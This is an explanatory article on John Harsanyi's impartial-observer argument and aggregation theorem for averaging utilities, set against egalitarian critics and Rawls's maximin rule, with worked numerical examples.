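# Harsanyi's impartial-observer argument for averaging utilities and against extra weight for equality

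## What a social welfare function is and what Harsanyi set out to show

John Harsanyi (1920–2000) was a Hungarian-born economist who shared the 1994 Nobel prize in economics for his work on game theory. In moral philosophy he is known for an argument, first published in 1953, about how to rank societies from better to worse. Harsanyi held that a moral judgement about a society is the choice a rational person would make if they had an equal chance of being anyone in it. This imagined chooser, the impartial observer, would rank societies by the arithmetic mean of their members' utilities. A person's utility is a number that reflects how much they prefer some situations to others. Harsanyi also held that adding a bonus for equality to this average counts a second time something the utilities already contain.

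Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, think this work may be "the most important contribution to ethical theory of the last century", and suspect that philosophers have largely neglected it because of its mathematics. Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, concluded that the observer argument cannot fully derive utilitarianism, the doctrine that the better outcome is the one with more welfare in total or on average, from impartiality.

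### Social welfare functions

A social welfare function is a rule that gives each social situation a number, so that situations can be ranked from better to worse. The classical utilitarians, from Jeremy Bentham to Francis Edgeworth, in effect used the sum of everyone's utility. They assumed that utility was a quantity and that one person's utility could be compared with another's. Economists who followed Vilfredo Pareto attacked both assumptions, and in 1938 the American economist Abram Bergson offered a replacement that needed neither. Bergson's function could be any mathematical function of economic and other social variables, and each person was to choose its form according to their own ethical or political values. Economists generally agreed on only one restriction, that the function should rise with individual utilities, so that if somebody prefers situation X to situation Y and nobody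 prefers Y to X, then X ranks higher.

That leaves many functions to choose from. Suppose two people have utilities of 9 and 1 in situation X, and of 4 and 4 in situation Y. A function that adds the utilities gives 10 for X and 8 for Y, so X is better. A function that multiplies them gives 9 for X and 16 for Y, so Y is better. Bergson's framework admits both, since with positive utilities both functions rise whenever either person's utility rises. Economists often choose a function like the second. Boadway and Bruce (1984), in a textbook of welfare economics, describe the common practice of giving the function a curved shape, which builds in the view that inequality of utilities is undesirable in itself. Harsanyi wanted to show that a rational and impartial person is not free to choose between such functions.

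To get there he needed numbers that can be meaningfully added, and most economists of the time thought there were none. They worked with ordinal utility, which is only a ranking. If someone likes tea best, then coffee, then water, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent this ranking as well as 300, 2 and 1 do. With cardinal utility, the sizes of the gaps between the numbers are meaningful too. According to the economist Lemieux, abandoning cardinal utility was one of the two major changes that the "new welfare economics" of the 1930s and 1940s brought to the study of social welfare.

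Adding utilities across people also requires that the gaps on one person's scale be comparable with those on another's. In the 1930s the British economist Lionel Robbins argued that no observation could settle whether one person gets more satisfaction from something than another does. In his view, such comparisons are value judgements and have no place in a science. Many of his colleagues agreed, which severely limited the policies they could assess. An economist with only ordinal, non-comparable utilities can approve a change that benefits someone and harms nobody, but has no basis for assessing a tax that takes from the rich and gives to the poor.

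Harsanyi (1977), in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour*, traced the resistance to the early days of logical positivism, a philosophical movement that held a claim about the world to be meaningful only if observation could test it. He thought economists had stayed loyal to the doctrine long after it was obsolete. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, is harsher, arguing that the unreflective use of positivism did great harm to welfare economics. One of his examples is Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951. Arrow proved that no method can turn every possible combination of individual rankings into a coherent social ranking while meeting a few mild-looking conditions. One condition requires the social ranking of two options to depend only on how individuals rank those two. Pearce blames positivism for Arrow's decision to impose this condition on every ethical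 method of combining preferences, and for economists' habit of treating the theorem as a disturbing paradox.

### Building a utility scale from choices

Game theory offered a way back to cardinal utility. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to construct a utility scale using only a person's choices among prospects. A prospect is a set of possible outcomes, each with a probability. For example, a lottery ticket is a prospect, and so is going out without an umbrella when it may rain.

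Suppose Ann may end up with a yearly income of $10,000, $30,000 or $50,000, and prefers more to less. We assign the lowest income a utility of 0 and the highest a utility of 1. To find the utility of $30,000, we offer Ann a choice between $30,000 for certain and a gamble that yields $50,000 with probability p and $10,000 otherwise. She takes the gamble if p is close to 1 and the sure income if p is close to 0, and at some value in between she is indifferent. If that value is 0.75, then $30,000 has a utility of 0.75. If she were indifferent at even odds, its utility would be 0.5, halfway between the other two. She needs better odds than that to give up the sure income, so its utility is closer to that of $50,000.

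This one answer is enough to predict other choices. Take a prospect with a 50 per cent chance of $30,000 and a 50 per cent chance of $10,000. Ann regards the $30,000 as exactly as good as the gamble above, so one can put the gamble in its place. She then has a 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 chance of $50,000, and gets $10,000 otherwise. The prospect therefore has a utility of 0.375, and Ann should give it up for a straight 40 per cent chance of $50,000. The same number comes from multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding the results (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0), which is the prospect's expected utility. In general, for a prospect with outcomes x1 to xk and probabilities p1 to pk:

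U(prospect) = p1U(x1) + p2U(x2) + ... + pkU(xk)

A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility scale is one on which the preferred prospect always has the higher expected utility. The scale can extend beyond its original endpoints. Suppose Ann's scale starts with $10,000 at 0 and $50,000 at 1. If she is indifferent between $50,000 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of $100,000 with a 20 per cent chance of $10,000, then $100,000 must have a utility of 1/0.8, or 1.25. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use bananas, strawberries and coconuts to construct the same kind of scale.

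The construction works only for someone whose preferences are orderly in certain ways. There are several equivalent lists of requirements, and a standard one has four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two prospects, the person either prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: a person who likes a first prospect at least as much as a second, and the second at least as much as a third, likes the first at least as much as the third.
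- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then a gamble between A and C is better than B when the chance of A is high enough, and worse than B when it is low enough. No outcome is so good or so terrible that it outweighs every probability.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a given chance of A, with C otherwise, is better than the same chance of B, with C otherwise.

The theory also assumes that only overall probabilities matter, so a gamble whose prizes are themselves gambles is exactly as good as a single gamble with the same probabilities of the final prizes. Completeness and transitivity alone would yield only a ranking. Continuity guarantees some probability at which Ann is indifferent, and independence justifies replacing her $30,000 with an equivalent gamble. Most of the controversy about the theory concerns independence.

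Ann's choices do not determine where the scale starts or how large its units are. If we gave her lowest income 20 and her highest 60, $30,000 would get 50, and the new numbers would predict exactly the same choices. Mongin and Pivato state in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* that one may multiply all the utilities by any positive number and add any constant, and that no other change preserves the expected-utility formula. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in the same way. These changes preserve the ratios between differences in utility, so on either scale, going from $10,000 to $30,000 is worth three times as much to Ann as going from $30,000 to $50,000.

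This freedom is harmless until we add different people's utilities. Suppose Bob gives the same answers as Ann, so his three incomes also get 0, 0.75 and 1. Multiplying these numbers by four gives 0, 3 and 4, which describe his choices just as well. Now suppose $20,000 can go either to Ann, who has $10,000, or to Bob, who has $30,000. With the first set of numbers, Ann would gain 0.75 and Bob 0.25, so the sum of utilities is higher if Ann gets the money. If we use the second set for Bob, he would gain 1, and the sum is higher if he gets it. Their choices don't determine which set to use. A sum or average of utilities has no definite meaning without a common unit, so Harsanyi could not avoid the comparisons between people that Robbins had ruled out.

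Ann's scale also illustrates the diminishing marginal utility of income: each additional dollar adds less utility than the one before. Her first extra $20,000 adds 0.75, the next $20,000 adds 0.25, and the $50,000 after that adds another 0.25. If everyone has the same scale of this shape, an extra dollar adds more utility for a poor person than for a rich one. Mongin notes that, under standard economic assumptions, a utilitarian formula with identical utility functions then ranks equal incomes highest, even though it contains no term for equality.

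### How the argument developed

Vickrey wrote about choosing a society without knowing one's place in it before Harsanyi did. In *Measuring Marginal Utility by Reactions to Risk* (1945), he proposed inferring people's utility functions from their choices under risk, and saw that the method was relevant to the distribution of income. He asked in one informal paragraph which economy a person would want to join, given "an equal chance of landing in the shoes of each member of it". Harsanyi later wrote that he had worked independently of Vickrey.

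That work began with a two-page note in the *Journal of Political Economy*, *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking* (1953), which has no mathematical symbols. Harsanyi identified moral judgements with impersonal preferences, which are those someone would have if they knew nothing about their own position, and he treated this ignorance as an equal chance of occupying each position. A longer paper in the same journal in 1955 restated the argument, added in a footnote that the observer must take on other people's tastes along with their circumstances, and introduced a second theorem that needs no observer. Mongin and Pivato describe Harsanyi as "running against the tide" in these years, since the classic results on social welfare had left uncertainty out altogether. Economists took some time to see what the two papers had changed.

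Harsanyi published fuller versions two decades later, after the philosopher John Rawls had drawn a very different conclusion from a similar thought experiment. In 1975 he published a reply to Rawls and *Nonlinear Social Welfare Functions*, on functions other than a plain sum or mean. His book *Rational Behavior and Bargaining Equilibrium in Games and Social Situations* (1977) gives the argument in its most developed form, and his essay of the same year on morality and rational behaviour is more accessible.

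### The conclusion and the three routes to it

For a society of n people, the conclusion is that

W = (U1 + U2 + ... + Un)/n

where W is social welfare and U1 to Un are the members' von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. In Mongin and Pivato's reconstruction, three assumptions lead to it. The observer's preferences satisfy the axioms listed above. The moral ranking of any two prospects for society is the observer's ranking of them when she has probability 1/n of being each member. And when she imagines being a particular member, whose preferences also satisfy the axioms, she adopts that person's preferences as her own. The mean is then just an expected utility in which every probability is 1/n.

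Each person's utility enters the formula once, with equal weight. In the earlier example, with the utilities on a common scale, X has a mean of 5 and Y a mean of 4, so X is better despite its inequality. Harsanyi allowed no further term that could reverse this ranking. Harsanyi (1985) still held that only the equal consideration of people's interests is valuable in itself, and that economic equality is valuable because marginal utility diminishes. His critics doubt, among other things, that utilities derived from preferences over gambles measure how well people's lives go.

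Harsanyi had two other arguments for adding utilities, which people often confuse with this one. The aggregation theorem has no imagined observer. It assumes that social preferences depend only on individuals' preferences (the individualism postulate) and shows that if individuals and society all satisfy the expected-utility axioms, social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. The separability theorem, which the economist Marcus Fleming proved in 1952, doesn't use probabilities. It assumes that when two outcomes differ only for two people, everyone else's situation doesn't affect which outcome is better. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, Harsanyi insisted that a critic could refute his case for utilitarianism only by showing that all three arguments fail to support it.

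## Deciding that only individuals' interests count

All three of Harsanyi's arguments start from the premise that only the preferences of individual members may affect how societies are ranked. He named this premise the individualism postulate in 1975.

Harsanyi's reason was moral. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report, his 1955 paper contrasted the postulate with any appeal to "the separate interests of a superindividual state or of impersonal cultural values". Suppose a government can spend its money on a monument or on better roads, and every citizen is indifferent between the two plans. Under the postulate, the plans are equally good even if the monument would add to the nation's glory, because the nation has no interests apart from those of the people in it. But if Ann wants her country to have a great monument, building it raises her utility, and the monument counts to that extent.

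In his 1977 essay on morality and rational behaviour, Harsanyi took a person's own wants as the final test of what is good for that person, a principle he called preference autonomy. He therefore rejected the hedonistic utilitarianism of the nineteenth century, which counted only pleasure and pain, because people often care more about getting a good job or solving a problem than about the feelings that follow. He also rejected the utilitarianism of the philosopher G. E. Moore, which counted mental states with intrinsic worth, such as the appreciation of art, because he saw no way to prove that people ought to pursue these if they want other things.

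Harsanyi counted only people's true preferences towards social welfare, meaning those they would have if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned carefully in a suitable state of mind. These can differ from their manifest preferences, which show in their behaviour, because people sometimes act on false beliefs or in fits of temper. He had already allowed this reading in 1955, but warned about going further. If we replaced people's preferences with those they *ought* to have by some ethical standard, the postulate would lose most of its individualistic meaning, because any impersonal value could then be counted as an individual's preference.

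### Three conditions of different strength

Several conditions express the idea that only individuals count, and they have very different consequences. The condition that economists attached to Bergson's social welfare functions has the mildest effects. It requires social welfare to rise with individual utilities, but leaves open whether to add the utilities or multiply them.

The individualism postulate Harsanyi used in 1955 requires society to be indifferent between two prospects if every individual is. This seems weaker than Bergson's condition, because it doesn't require that a change everybody wants be an improvement. But it applies to prospects, including gambles over how a whole society will turn out, while Bergson's condition applied only to settled situations. Most of what follows depends on this difference.

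Economists call conditions of this kind Pareto conditions. Under "ex ante" Pareto, which applies to prospects before anyone knows the outcome, one prospect is better than another if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. "Ex post" Pareto applies the same test only to final outcomes. Anyone who accepts the ex ante condition must also accept the ex post one, because a certain outcome is a prospect with a probability of 1. The reverse does not hold, and some of Harsanyi's critics accept the ex post condition but reject the ex ante one.

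Fleming (1952), in *A Cardinal Concept of Welfare*, relied on a condition that goes further than Bergson's without mentioning chances. Harsanyi restated it as Postulate E in his 1955 paper. Suppose Ann prefers X to Y, Bob prefers Y to X, and everyone else is indifferent. Now take a second pair of situations, X′ and Y′. Ann and Bob are exactly as well off in X′ as in X, and in Y′ as in Y. Everyone else is indifferent between X′ and Y′, but may be much richer or poorer than in the first pair. Fleming's condition requires society to rank X′ and Y′ in the same way as X and Y, so that only Ann's and Bob's interests settle the conflict between them.

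This excludes, for example, a function that adds up everyone's utility and subtracts half the gap between the best-off and the worst-off person. The function satisfies Bergson's condition, because an extra unit for the best-off person raises the sum by 1 and the penalty by only 0.5. Suppose Ann and Bob have utilities of 9 and 1 in X and 4 each in Y, and the choice between X and Y does not affect a third person, Cal.

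| Cal's utility | X: total minus half the gap | Y: total minus half the gap | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14 − 4 = 10 | 12 − 0 = 12 | Y |
| 10 | 20 − 4.5 = 15.5 | 18 − 3 = 15 | X |

When Cal has 4, giving Ann and Bob 4 each makes everyone equal. When he has 10, the gap is large whatever happens to them, so equalising the two does less to reduce inequality overall. An egalitarian might find it sensible to let Cal's level affect how Ann and Bob's shares are chosen, since equality is a relation among all the members of a society, but Fleming's condition rules this out.

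The condition still allows some concern for equality. Multiplying utilities passes the test, because Cal's number multiplies the scores of X and Y alike and so cannot change their order. When utilities are positive, multiplying them ranks outcomes in the same way as adding their logarithms, so this function is equivalent to a sum of logarithms rather than of the original utilities. Roughly, Fleming's condition shows that social welfare is a sum on *some* scale of individual utility. Harsanyi used his aggregation theorem to answer the separate question of whether people's choices among gambles depend on that same scale.

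### The aggregation theorem with two people

The theorem derives a weighted sum of individuals' utilities from the individualism postulate and the assumption that both individual and social preferences satisfy the expected-utility axioms. An example with two people is enough to show how the derivation works.

Write (2,0) for an outcome in which Ann has utility 2 and Bob has 0. A coin toss will produce (2,0) on heads and (0,2) on tails. Ann's expected utility is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1, and so is Bob's. Each of them is therefore indifferent between the toss and the outcome (1,1) for certain. By the individualism postulate, society is indifferent as well. And because society's preferences satisfy the expected-utility axioms, the social welfare of the toss is the average of the welfare of its two possible outcomes:

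W(1,1) = 0.5 × W(2,0) + 0.5 × W(0,2)

The argument now assumes for the first time that Ann and Bob matter equally. This makes (2,0) and (0,2) equally good, because they differ only in who gets what. Since their values average W(1,1), each unequal outcome is exactly as good as (1,1), the equal outcome with the same total.

Multiplying utilities does not satisfy the equation. The product is 1 for (1,1) and 0 for both (2,0) and (0,2), and the average of 0 and 0 is not 1. Multiplying the two people's *expected* utilities instead gives 1 × 1 = 1 for the toss and restores society's indifference. But then a toss between two outcomes worth 0 is worth 1, which the expected-utility axioms rule out. (The economist Peter Diamond thought this was a fault in the axioms.) So one can keep the product only by giving up either the individualism postulate or expected utility for society.

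The general proof uses the same trick twice. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk present it with fruit, but it is easier to follow with utilities. Set the social welfare of (0,0) at 0, and compare two coin tosses:

- Heads gives (a,b) and tails gives (0,0).
- Heads gives (a,0) and tails gives (0,b).

In both tosses Ann has an even chance of a and otherwise gets 0, and Bob has an even chance of b and otherwise gets 0. Ann and Bob are each indifferent between the tosses, so society is too. Half of W(a,b) must then equal half of W(a,0) plus half of W(0,b), so W(a,b) = W(a,0) + W(0,b). Social welfare is therefore the sum of one part for Ann and one for Bob.

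It remains to find the size of each part. Suppose a lies between 0 and 1. By the way the utility scale works, Ann is indifferent between having a for certain and having a chance a of utility 1, with 0 otherwise. Bob has 0 either way. Society must be indifferent again, so W(a,0) is a times W(1,0). The same reasoning applies to Bob. If we call W(1,0) Ann's weight and W(0,1) Bob's weight, the result is

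W(a,b) = Ann's weight × a + Bob's weight × b

The argument extends to larger societies and to utilities outside the range from 0 to 1. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk attribute the additive form mainly to the laws of probability, which expected utility inherits. Ex ante Pareto links outcomes that people receive together to outcomes they receive separately, each with the same chance.

This proof assumes that any outcome for Ann can occur together with any outcome for Bob. Without this assumption, the pairs (a,0) and (0,b) might not exist. Harsanyi relied on it from the start but stated it only in 1992, nine years after the philosopher Michael Resnik had pointed it out. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk regard it as harmless because they think ethicists can consider situations that are merely logically possible. Other mathematicians and economists have proved the original theorem without it, but the weights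 are then not unique.

### What settles the weights

Ann's weight and Bob's weight can be almost anything. Let Ann's be 3 and Bob's 1. Then (2,0) is worth 6, (0,2) is worth 2 and (1,1) is worth 4, the average of 6 and 2, as the equation requires. A society that cares three times as much about Ann as about Bob satisfies every premise of the theorem. So does a society that gives Bob a weight of −1, treating each of his gains as a loss. When Ann and Bob are both indifferent between two prospects, this society is indifferent too, which is all the individualism postulate of 1955 requires. Harsanyi acknowledged in a footnote that ruling out negative weights would require another postulate.

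Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, showed how the signs of the weights depend on the Pareto condition. With the condition on indifference alone, a weight can be positive or negative. If society must also rank X at least as high as Y whenever everyone does, no weight can be negative. Making all the weights positive requires a further condition, that society rank X above Y whenever everyone ranks X at least as high as Y and someone ranks it higher. Harsanyi's 1977 version of the theorem starts from a condition of this stronger kind, so its weights are positive. To conclude that they are also equal, he needed a separate symmetry axiom, which requires society to treat individuals equally.

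Equal weights mean little, however, without a common unit. The unit of each person's scale is arbitrary, so rescaling the utilities can turn any positive weights into weights of 1. Even the society that cares three times as much about Ann can then be described as adding up utilities without weights, with its partiality hidden in the units.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk remove this freedom with a principle about well-being: if two outcomes differ only in who has which level of well-being, they are equally good. So if one person is to have a low level and the other a high one, it makes no difference which of them is Ann and which is Bob. Since social welfare is a sum of utilities, going from the low level to the high one must add the same number to Ann's utility as to Bob's. This holds for any two levels, so their utility scales can differ only by an added constant, which cancels out in every comparison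 of outcomes. The principle assumes that one can tell whether Ann is better off than Bob. *Utilitarianism with and without Expected Utility* makes that assumption from the start, using one ranking for comparisons both within a life and between lives, and lists impartiality as a third premise alongside expected utility and strong Pareto.

The economist Amartya Sen also objected that the theorem derives its weights from one fixed set of utility functions, one for each individual and one for society. If Bob's tastes changed, his weight could change too, but a utilitarian wants weights that don't depend on what people prefer. Mongin answered this by proving a version for a rule that has to handle every possible combination of von Neumann–Morgenstern utility functions. He needed one extra condition, that the ranking of two options depend only on the utilities people get from those two, and the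 same weights then apply to every combination. He concluded that this removed at least one major obstacle to using the theorem as an argument for utilitarianism. His result doesn't make the weights equal, but it provides a fixed set of weights to which the symmetry axiom can apply.

Harsanyi thought that the theorem should interest even those who consider comparisons of different people's utilities meaningless. A rational person who lacks statistics must still act *as if* they had assigned probabilities to the possibilities. Similarly, he thought, someone who accepts the theorem's premises must act as if they had compared people's utilities, because their choices reveal how they trade one person's gains against another's. John Broome thinks that the theorem assumes such comparisons, Richard Jeffrey thought that one could derive them from it, and Jacob Nebel has recently argued that it neither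 assumes nor implies them. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk side with Nebel. On their reading, the weights convert each person's utility into moral value, and the theorem adds up those moral values.

### How much the ex ante condition asks

Harsanyi called his Pareto axiom "a very weak and hardly objectionable moral postulate", and judged that the theorem rests on much weaker philosophical assumptions than the impartial-observer argument. That description of the axiom is fair for final outcomes, since few people would insist on an outcome that is worse for somebody and better for nobody. It is more doubtful for prospects, partly because people can agree on a choice for incompatible reasons.

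Suppose Ann and Bob can join a venture. If it succeeds, Ann gets a utility of 2 and Bob gets 0. If it fails, Ann gets 0 and Bob gets 2. If they stay out, they get 1.5 each. Ann believes the venture has an 80 per cent chance of success, and Bob believes it has an 80 per cent chance of failure, so each expects 1.6 from it. Both want to go ahead, so the venture is better by ex ante Pareto. Yet their utilities add up to 2 whether it succeeds or fails, and to 3 if they stay out, so someone who adds up utilities would prefer staying out whatever the probability of success. Ann and Bob agree only because at least one of them is badly wrong about the odds. According to Mongin and Pivato (2018), the ex ante and ex post approaches are compatible under risk, where everyone works with the same known probabilities, but not under uncertainty, where beliefs may differ. Harsanyi's theorem concerns risk,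 and a coin toss is a safe example because nobody disputes the odds.

### Equality as a value that belongs to no one

Even when everyone agrees on the odds, the postulate conflicts with a familiar view of equality. The earlier function, which subtracts half the gap from the total, gives (1,1) a score of 2 and gives (2,0) and (0,2) a score of 1 each, so it ranks (1,1) above the coin toss. But Ann and Bob are both indifferent between (1,1) and the toss. If Bob resented Ann's luck, his utility would already be lower, and the total would reflect that. The function therefore subtracts a further unit of value that neither of them loses, and for Harsanyi that puts equality in the same category as the glory of the state.

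Harsanyi wrote in 1975 that people who find the plain sum too inegalitarian should reject the individualism postulate, not the axioms of rationality. But he thought that doing so had a serious drawback, because in many cases it would put egalitarian considerations ahead of humanitarian ones. A small change to the example illustrates this. If the prize in the toss rises from 2 to 2.2, Ann and Bob each expect 1.1, so both prefer the toss to (1,1). The function gives either outcome of the toss a score of 2.2 − 1.1 = 1.1, which is still below the 2 it gives (1,1), so society would refuse them a gamble they both want for the sake of equality.

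The American philosopher Larry Temkin accepts the description but does not find it embarrassing. In his book *Inequality* (1993), he argued that undeserved inequality is bad, even if it harms no one, because it is unfair for some to be worse off than others through no fault of their own. His main target was the principle that one situation cannot be worse than another in any respect unless it is worse for someone. He thought that most people reject this principle once they consider other ideals. If vicious people prosper while kind people suffer, many would think it more just for the vicious to fare less well, even if this did the kind no good. In another case, a policy uses up resources and leaves later generations poor, but also changes which people are born. Those people would never have existed under a different policy, so it is hard to name anyone for whom the policy was worse.

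The example about later generations is less of a threat to Harsanyi than the one about desert. It depends on a change in who exists, and his theorem concerns a fixed group of people, so he could accept Temkin's verdict and keep the postulate for fixed groups. In the desert example, the same people exist in both outcomes, so a defender of the postulate has to say that nothing is gained when the vicious do worse, unless this deters or satisfies somebody. Harsanyi would have said so, but many people would disagree.

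The British philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known argument on the other side in *Equality or Priority?*, a lecture of 1991. If inequality is bad in itself, removing it by any means must be an improvement in one respect. Suppose a natural disaster reduces the better-off to the level of the worst-off, who gain nothing. On this view, the disaster is in one way good. Similarly, if some people are blind and others can see, it would be in one way better if everyone were blind. Parfit found it hard to believe that a change could be better in any way when it is better for nobody. He noted that this argument, called the levelling-down objection, applies only to people who think that inequality makes an outcome worse. Someone who objects to inequality only when it results from wrongdoing has no reason to welcome the disaster.

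Temkin replies that egalitarians care about other things besides equality, including people's welfare. He thinks universal blindness would be better in one respect, but that blinding the sighted would still be monstrous. Similarly, under the function with the gap penalty, levelling (9,1) down to (1,1) removes a penalty of 4 but lowers the total by 8, so the score falls from 6 to 2. An egalitarian of this kind never recommends levelling down. That answers the charge that the view has terrible consequences, but it doesn't answer Parfit's question, which was whether the disaster would be good in any way at all.

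Such an egalitarian also satisfies ex post Pareto, so the levelling-down objection does not establish the postulate that Harsanyi needed. His disagreement with egalitarians concerns uncertain prospects, and they have a reply. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list several writers who accept the Pareto condition for certain outcomes but deny it for uncertain prospects, among them Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve, whose principle is to decide as one would with full information. In the toss with the prize of 2.2, we don't know whether Ann or Bob will win, but we know that one will end up with 2.2 and the other with nothing. Someone who penalises the gap would choose (1,1) if they knew how the coin would land, whether heads or tails. It would be odd for them to choose the toss just because they don't know which. The argument will not persuade a utilitarian, who prefers a total of 2.2 to a total of 2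 either way, but it does show that an egalitarian who overrides everyone's expectations need not be confused, since each person's expectation is based on ignorance about who will lose.

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome tried to value equality without giving up the postulate by proposing that unfairness harms the person who suffers it. If Ann and Bob have equal claims to some good and Ann gets all of it, Bob is worse off both because he has less of the good and because he has been treated unfairly. If the unfairness lowers his utility by 0.5, the outcome we have been calling (2,0) is really (2,−0.5). Its total is 1.5, so a plain sum ranks it below (1,1). The conflict over prospects disappears as well. If we ignore the possibility that a fair toss itself removes some of the unfairness, each person now expects 0.75 from the original toss and prefers to have 1 for certain. Levelling down would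 be better for Bob after all, because it would end the unfairness to him.

The proposal fits Harsanyi's theorem less easily than it fits his postulate. Bob may not know that he has been treated unfairly, or may know and not mind. Broome can still count the harm, because he restates the theorem in terms of what is good for people instead of what they prefer. Harsanyi could count it only if Bob would mind once he was informed and thinking clearly. The proof also assumes that any outcome for Ann can be combined with any outcome for Bob. If Bob gets nothing, and part of his outcome is getting less than Ann, that outcome cannot be combined with one in which Ann also gets nothing. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's defence of the assumption does not cover logically impossible combinations like this one, so a follower of Broome would need one of the proofs that do not use the assumption.

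## Choosing as if one might be anyone

Harsanyi's older argument, unlike the aggregation theorem, relies on an imagined chooser, and its result depends on what she knows and how she handles uncertainty. The choosers in Rawls's similar thought experiment follow a different rule and reach a different ranking.

### Personal and moral preferences

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, imagined a wealthy capitalist comparing two social systems. Under socialism he would be a minor government official at best, so he prefers capitalism. This preference is natural, but nobody would call it a moral judgement. He would be making a moral judgement if he chose without knowing what his position would be under either system.

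People usually have a fair idea of where they would stand in society. In Harsanyi's view, they still express a moral preference if they seriously try to disregard this knowledge and choose as if they were equally likely to be anyone. So each person has two sets of preferences. Their personal preferences may favour themselves, their family, their friends or their social class, while their moral preferences give every member of society the same weight. For example, a capitalist can personally prefer capitalism but morally prefer socialism.

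Under the equal-chance assumption, the observer has a probability of 1/n of taking each of the n places in society. She knows how each member fares under each system, judged by that member's own tastes, but not which member she will be. In the earlier example, where Ann and Bob have 9 and 1 in situation X and 4 each in situation Y, she expects 5 from X and 4 from Y, so she chooses X.

### Two reasons for making the chances equal

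Harsanyi gave two justifications for the assumption in a footnote. One is the principle of indifference, used by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which says that possibilities should be treated as equally probable when no evidence favours any of them over the others. For example, if there are two urns with different mixtures of black and red balls, and you don't know which of them is in front of you, you should start by giving each a probability of one half. The other is the moral principle that basic moral judgements must give the same initial weight to everyone's interests. On this second justification, the fraction 1/n is a way of counting people equally, not an estimate of anything.

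The principle of indifference is the weaker support, because it doesn't determine how to divide up the possibilities. Suppose a society has one lord with a utility of 9 and nine serfs with a utility of 1 each. The observer's expected utility is 1.8 if the possibilities are the ten people and 5 if they are the two classes. A society in which everyone has 4 is therefore better than this one on the first division and worse on the second. Ignorance alone gives no reason to prefer either division, but the moral principle gives a reason to divide by person, because it concerns the interests of persons.

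But if the observer's chances of being each person are equal because everyone's interests ought to count equally, the observer's choice cannot also prove that moral principle. The thought experiment then adds only an account of how equal weights enter the ranking, as equal probabilities in a single person's expected utility.

### Rawls's original position and the maximin rule

In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* (first published in 1971), Rawls (1999) described people who must agree on principles for their society's basic structure, meaning its main institutions. In this "original position", they choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their social position, their talents or what they want from life. Rawls argued that they would agree on two principles. The first guarantees equal basic liberties and takes priority over the second, which requires fair equality of opportunity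 and permits inequalities of income and wealth only if they benefit the least advantaged. This condition on income and wealth is called the difference principle.

Rawls had more than one argument for the difference principle. In one, the parties begin with an equal division, since none of them can expect more than an equal share or has reason to accept less. They then allow inequalities that would make everybody better off. Because they started from equality, those who gain least have a kind of veto, and the others must be able to justify their larger gains to them.

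The better-known argument uses maximin, the rule that ranks options by their worst possible result. The worst place in X has a utility of 1 and the worst in Y has 4, so maximin favours Y. Rawls compared the two principles to what a person would choose if an enemy were to assign them their place in society. The parties don't believe in such an enemy, but he thought their situation justified the same caution.

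He did not recommend this caution in general, and gave an example of where it leads. Suppose one option yields either 0 or 1,000, and another yields either 0.001 or 1. Maximin selects the second option for the sake of the 0.001, and it would do so even if we replaced the 1,000 with a million. Following the economist William Fellner, Rawls held that the rule makes sense only in situations with three special features:

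- The chooser has no reliable basis for estimating probabilities.
- The chooser cares little about gains above the minimum that maximin secures.
- The other options have possible outcomes that one could hardly accept.

He thought the original position had all three to a high degree. The parties know so little about their society that they cannot even list the possible circumstances, let alone say how likely each one is. The two principles guarantee them a satisfactory minimum, while a society that maximised average utility might take away some people's liberties for the greater benefit of others.

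Harsanyi noted that Rawls accepted equal probabilities as reasonable if people in complete ignorance are to use probabilities at all. But Rawls objected to basing such an important decision on them, because no known fact about the society supports the assumption that one is equally likely to be anyone in it. Rawls also argued that the parties want their decision to seem responsible to their descendants, and that people are more reluctant to take great risks for their descendants than for themselves.

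Rawls also rejected an objection to maximising average happiness that might seem to help his case. Imagine a slaveholder who tells his slaves that slavery produces the highest average happiness in their society, and that in the original position he would have chosen to maximise the average, even at the risk of being a slave himself. The slaves might reply that no such choice ever took place and that nobody really shared the risk. According to Rawls, this reply fails because the agreement in his own theory is just as hypothetical. The slaves have to show instead that people in the original position would reject the slaveholder's principle.

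### Harsanyi's counterexamples

Harsanyi considered the original position a powerful idea and pointed out that he had used it before Rawls did. He thought Rawls had combined it with the wrong decision rule, maximin. By his account, maximin and similar rules were popular among decision theorists until the mid-1950s, when it became clear that they often lead to absurd decisions.

Suppose you live in New York and have two job offers. One is a tedious, badly paid job in the city. The other is an interesting, well-paid job in Chicago, but you must fly there, with a very small chance of a fatal crash. Maximin compares only the worst outcomes, which are a poor job if you stay and death if you go, so you must stay however safe the flight and however much you want the Chicago job. Someone who maximises expected utility weighs the risk against the gain. If death has a utility of 0, the New York job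 90 and the Chicago job 100, flying is the better choice as long as the chance of a fatal crash is below 10 per cent. Harsanyi added that a consistent follower of maximin could never cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married.

Harsanyi argued that maximin goes wrong because it violates the continuity axiom, letting a choice depend entirely on a possible disaster, however unlikely. He also argued that when maximin leads to sensible choices, those choices come close to maximizing expected utility.

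His next examples concern the difference principle, read as a general rule that the worst-off person's interests come first. A society consists of one doctor and two patients critically ill with pneumonia, and there is enough antibiotic for only one patient. Patient A is otherwise healthy. Patient B has terminal cancer, and the drug would prolong his life by several months. Under the difference principle, B should get the drug because he is worse off. Harsanyi thought that, on both utilitarian and common-sense grounds, A should get it because it would do him much more good.

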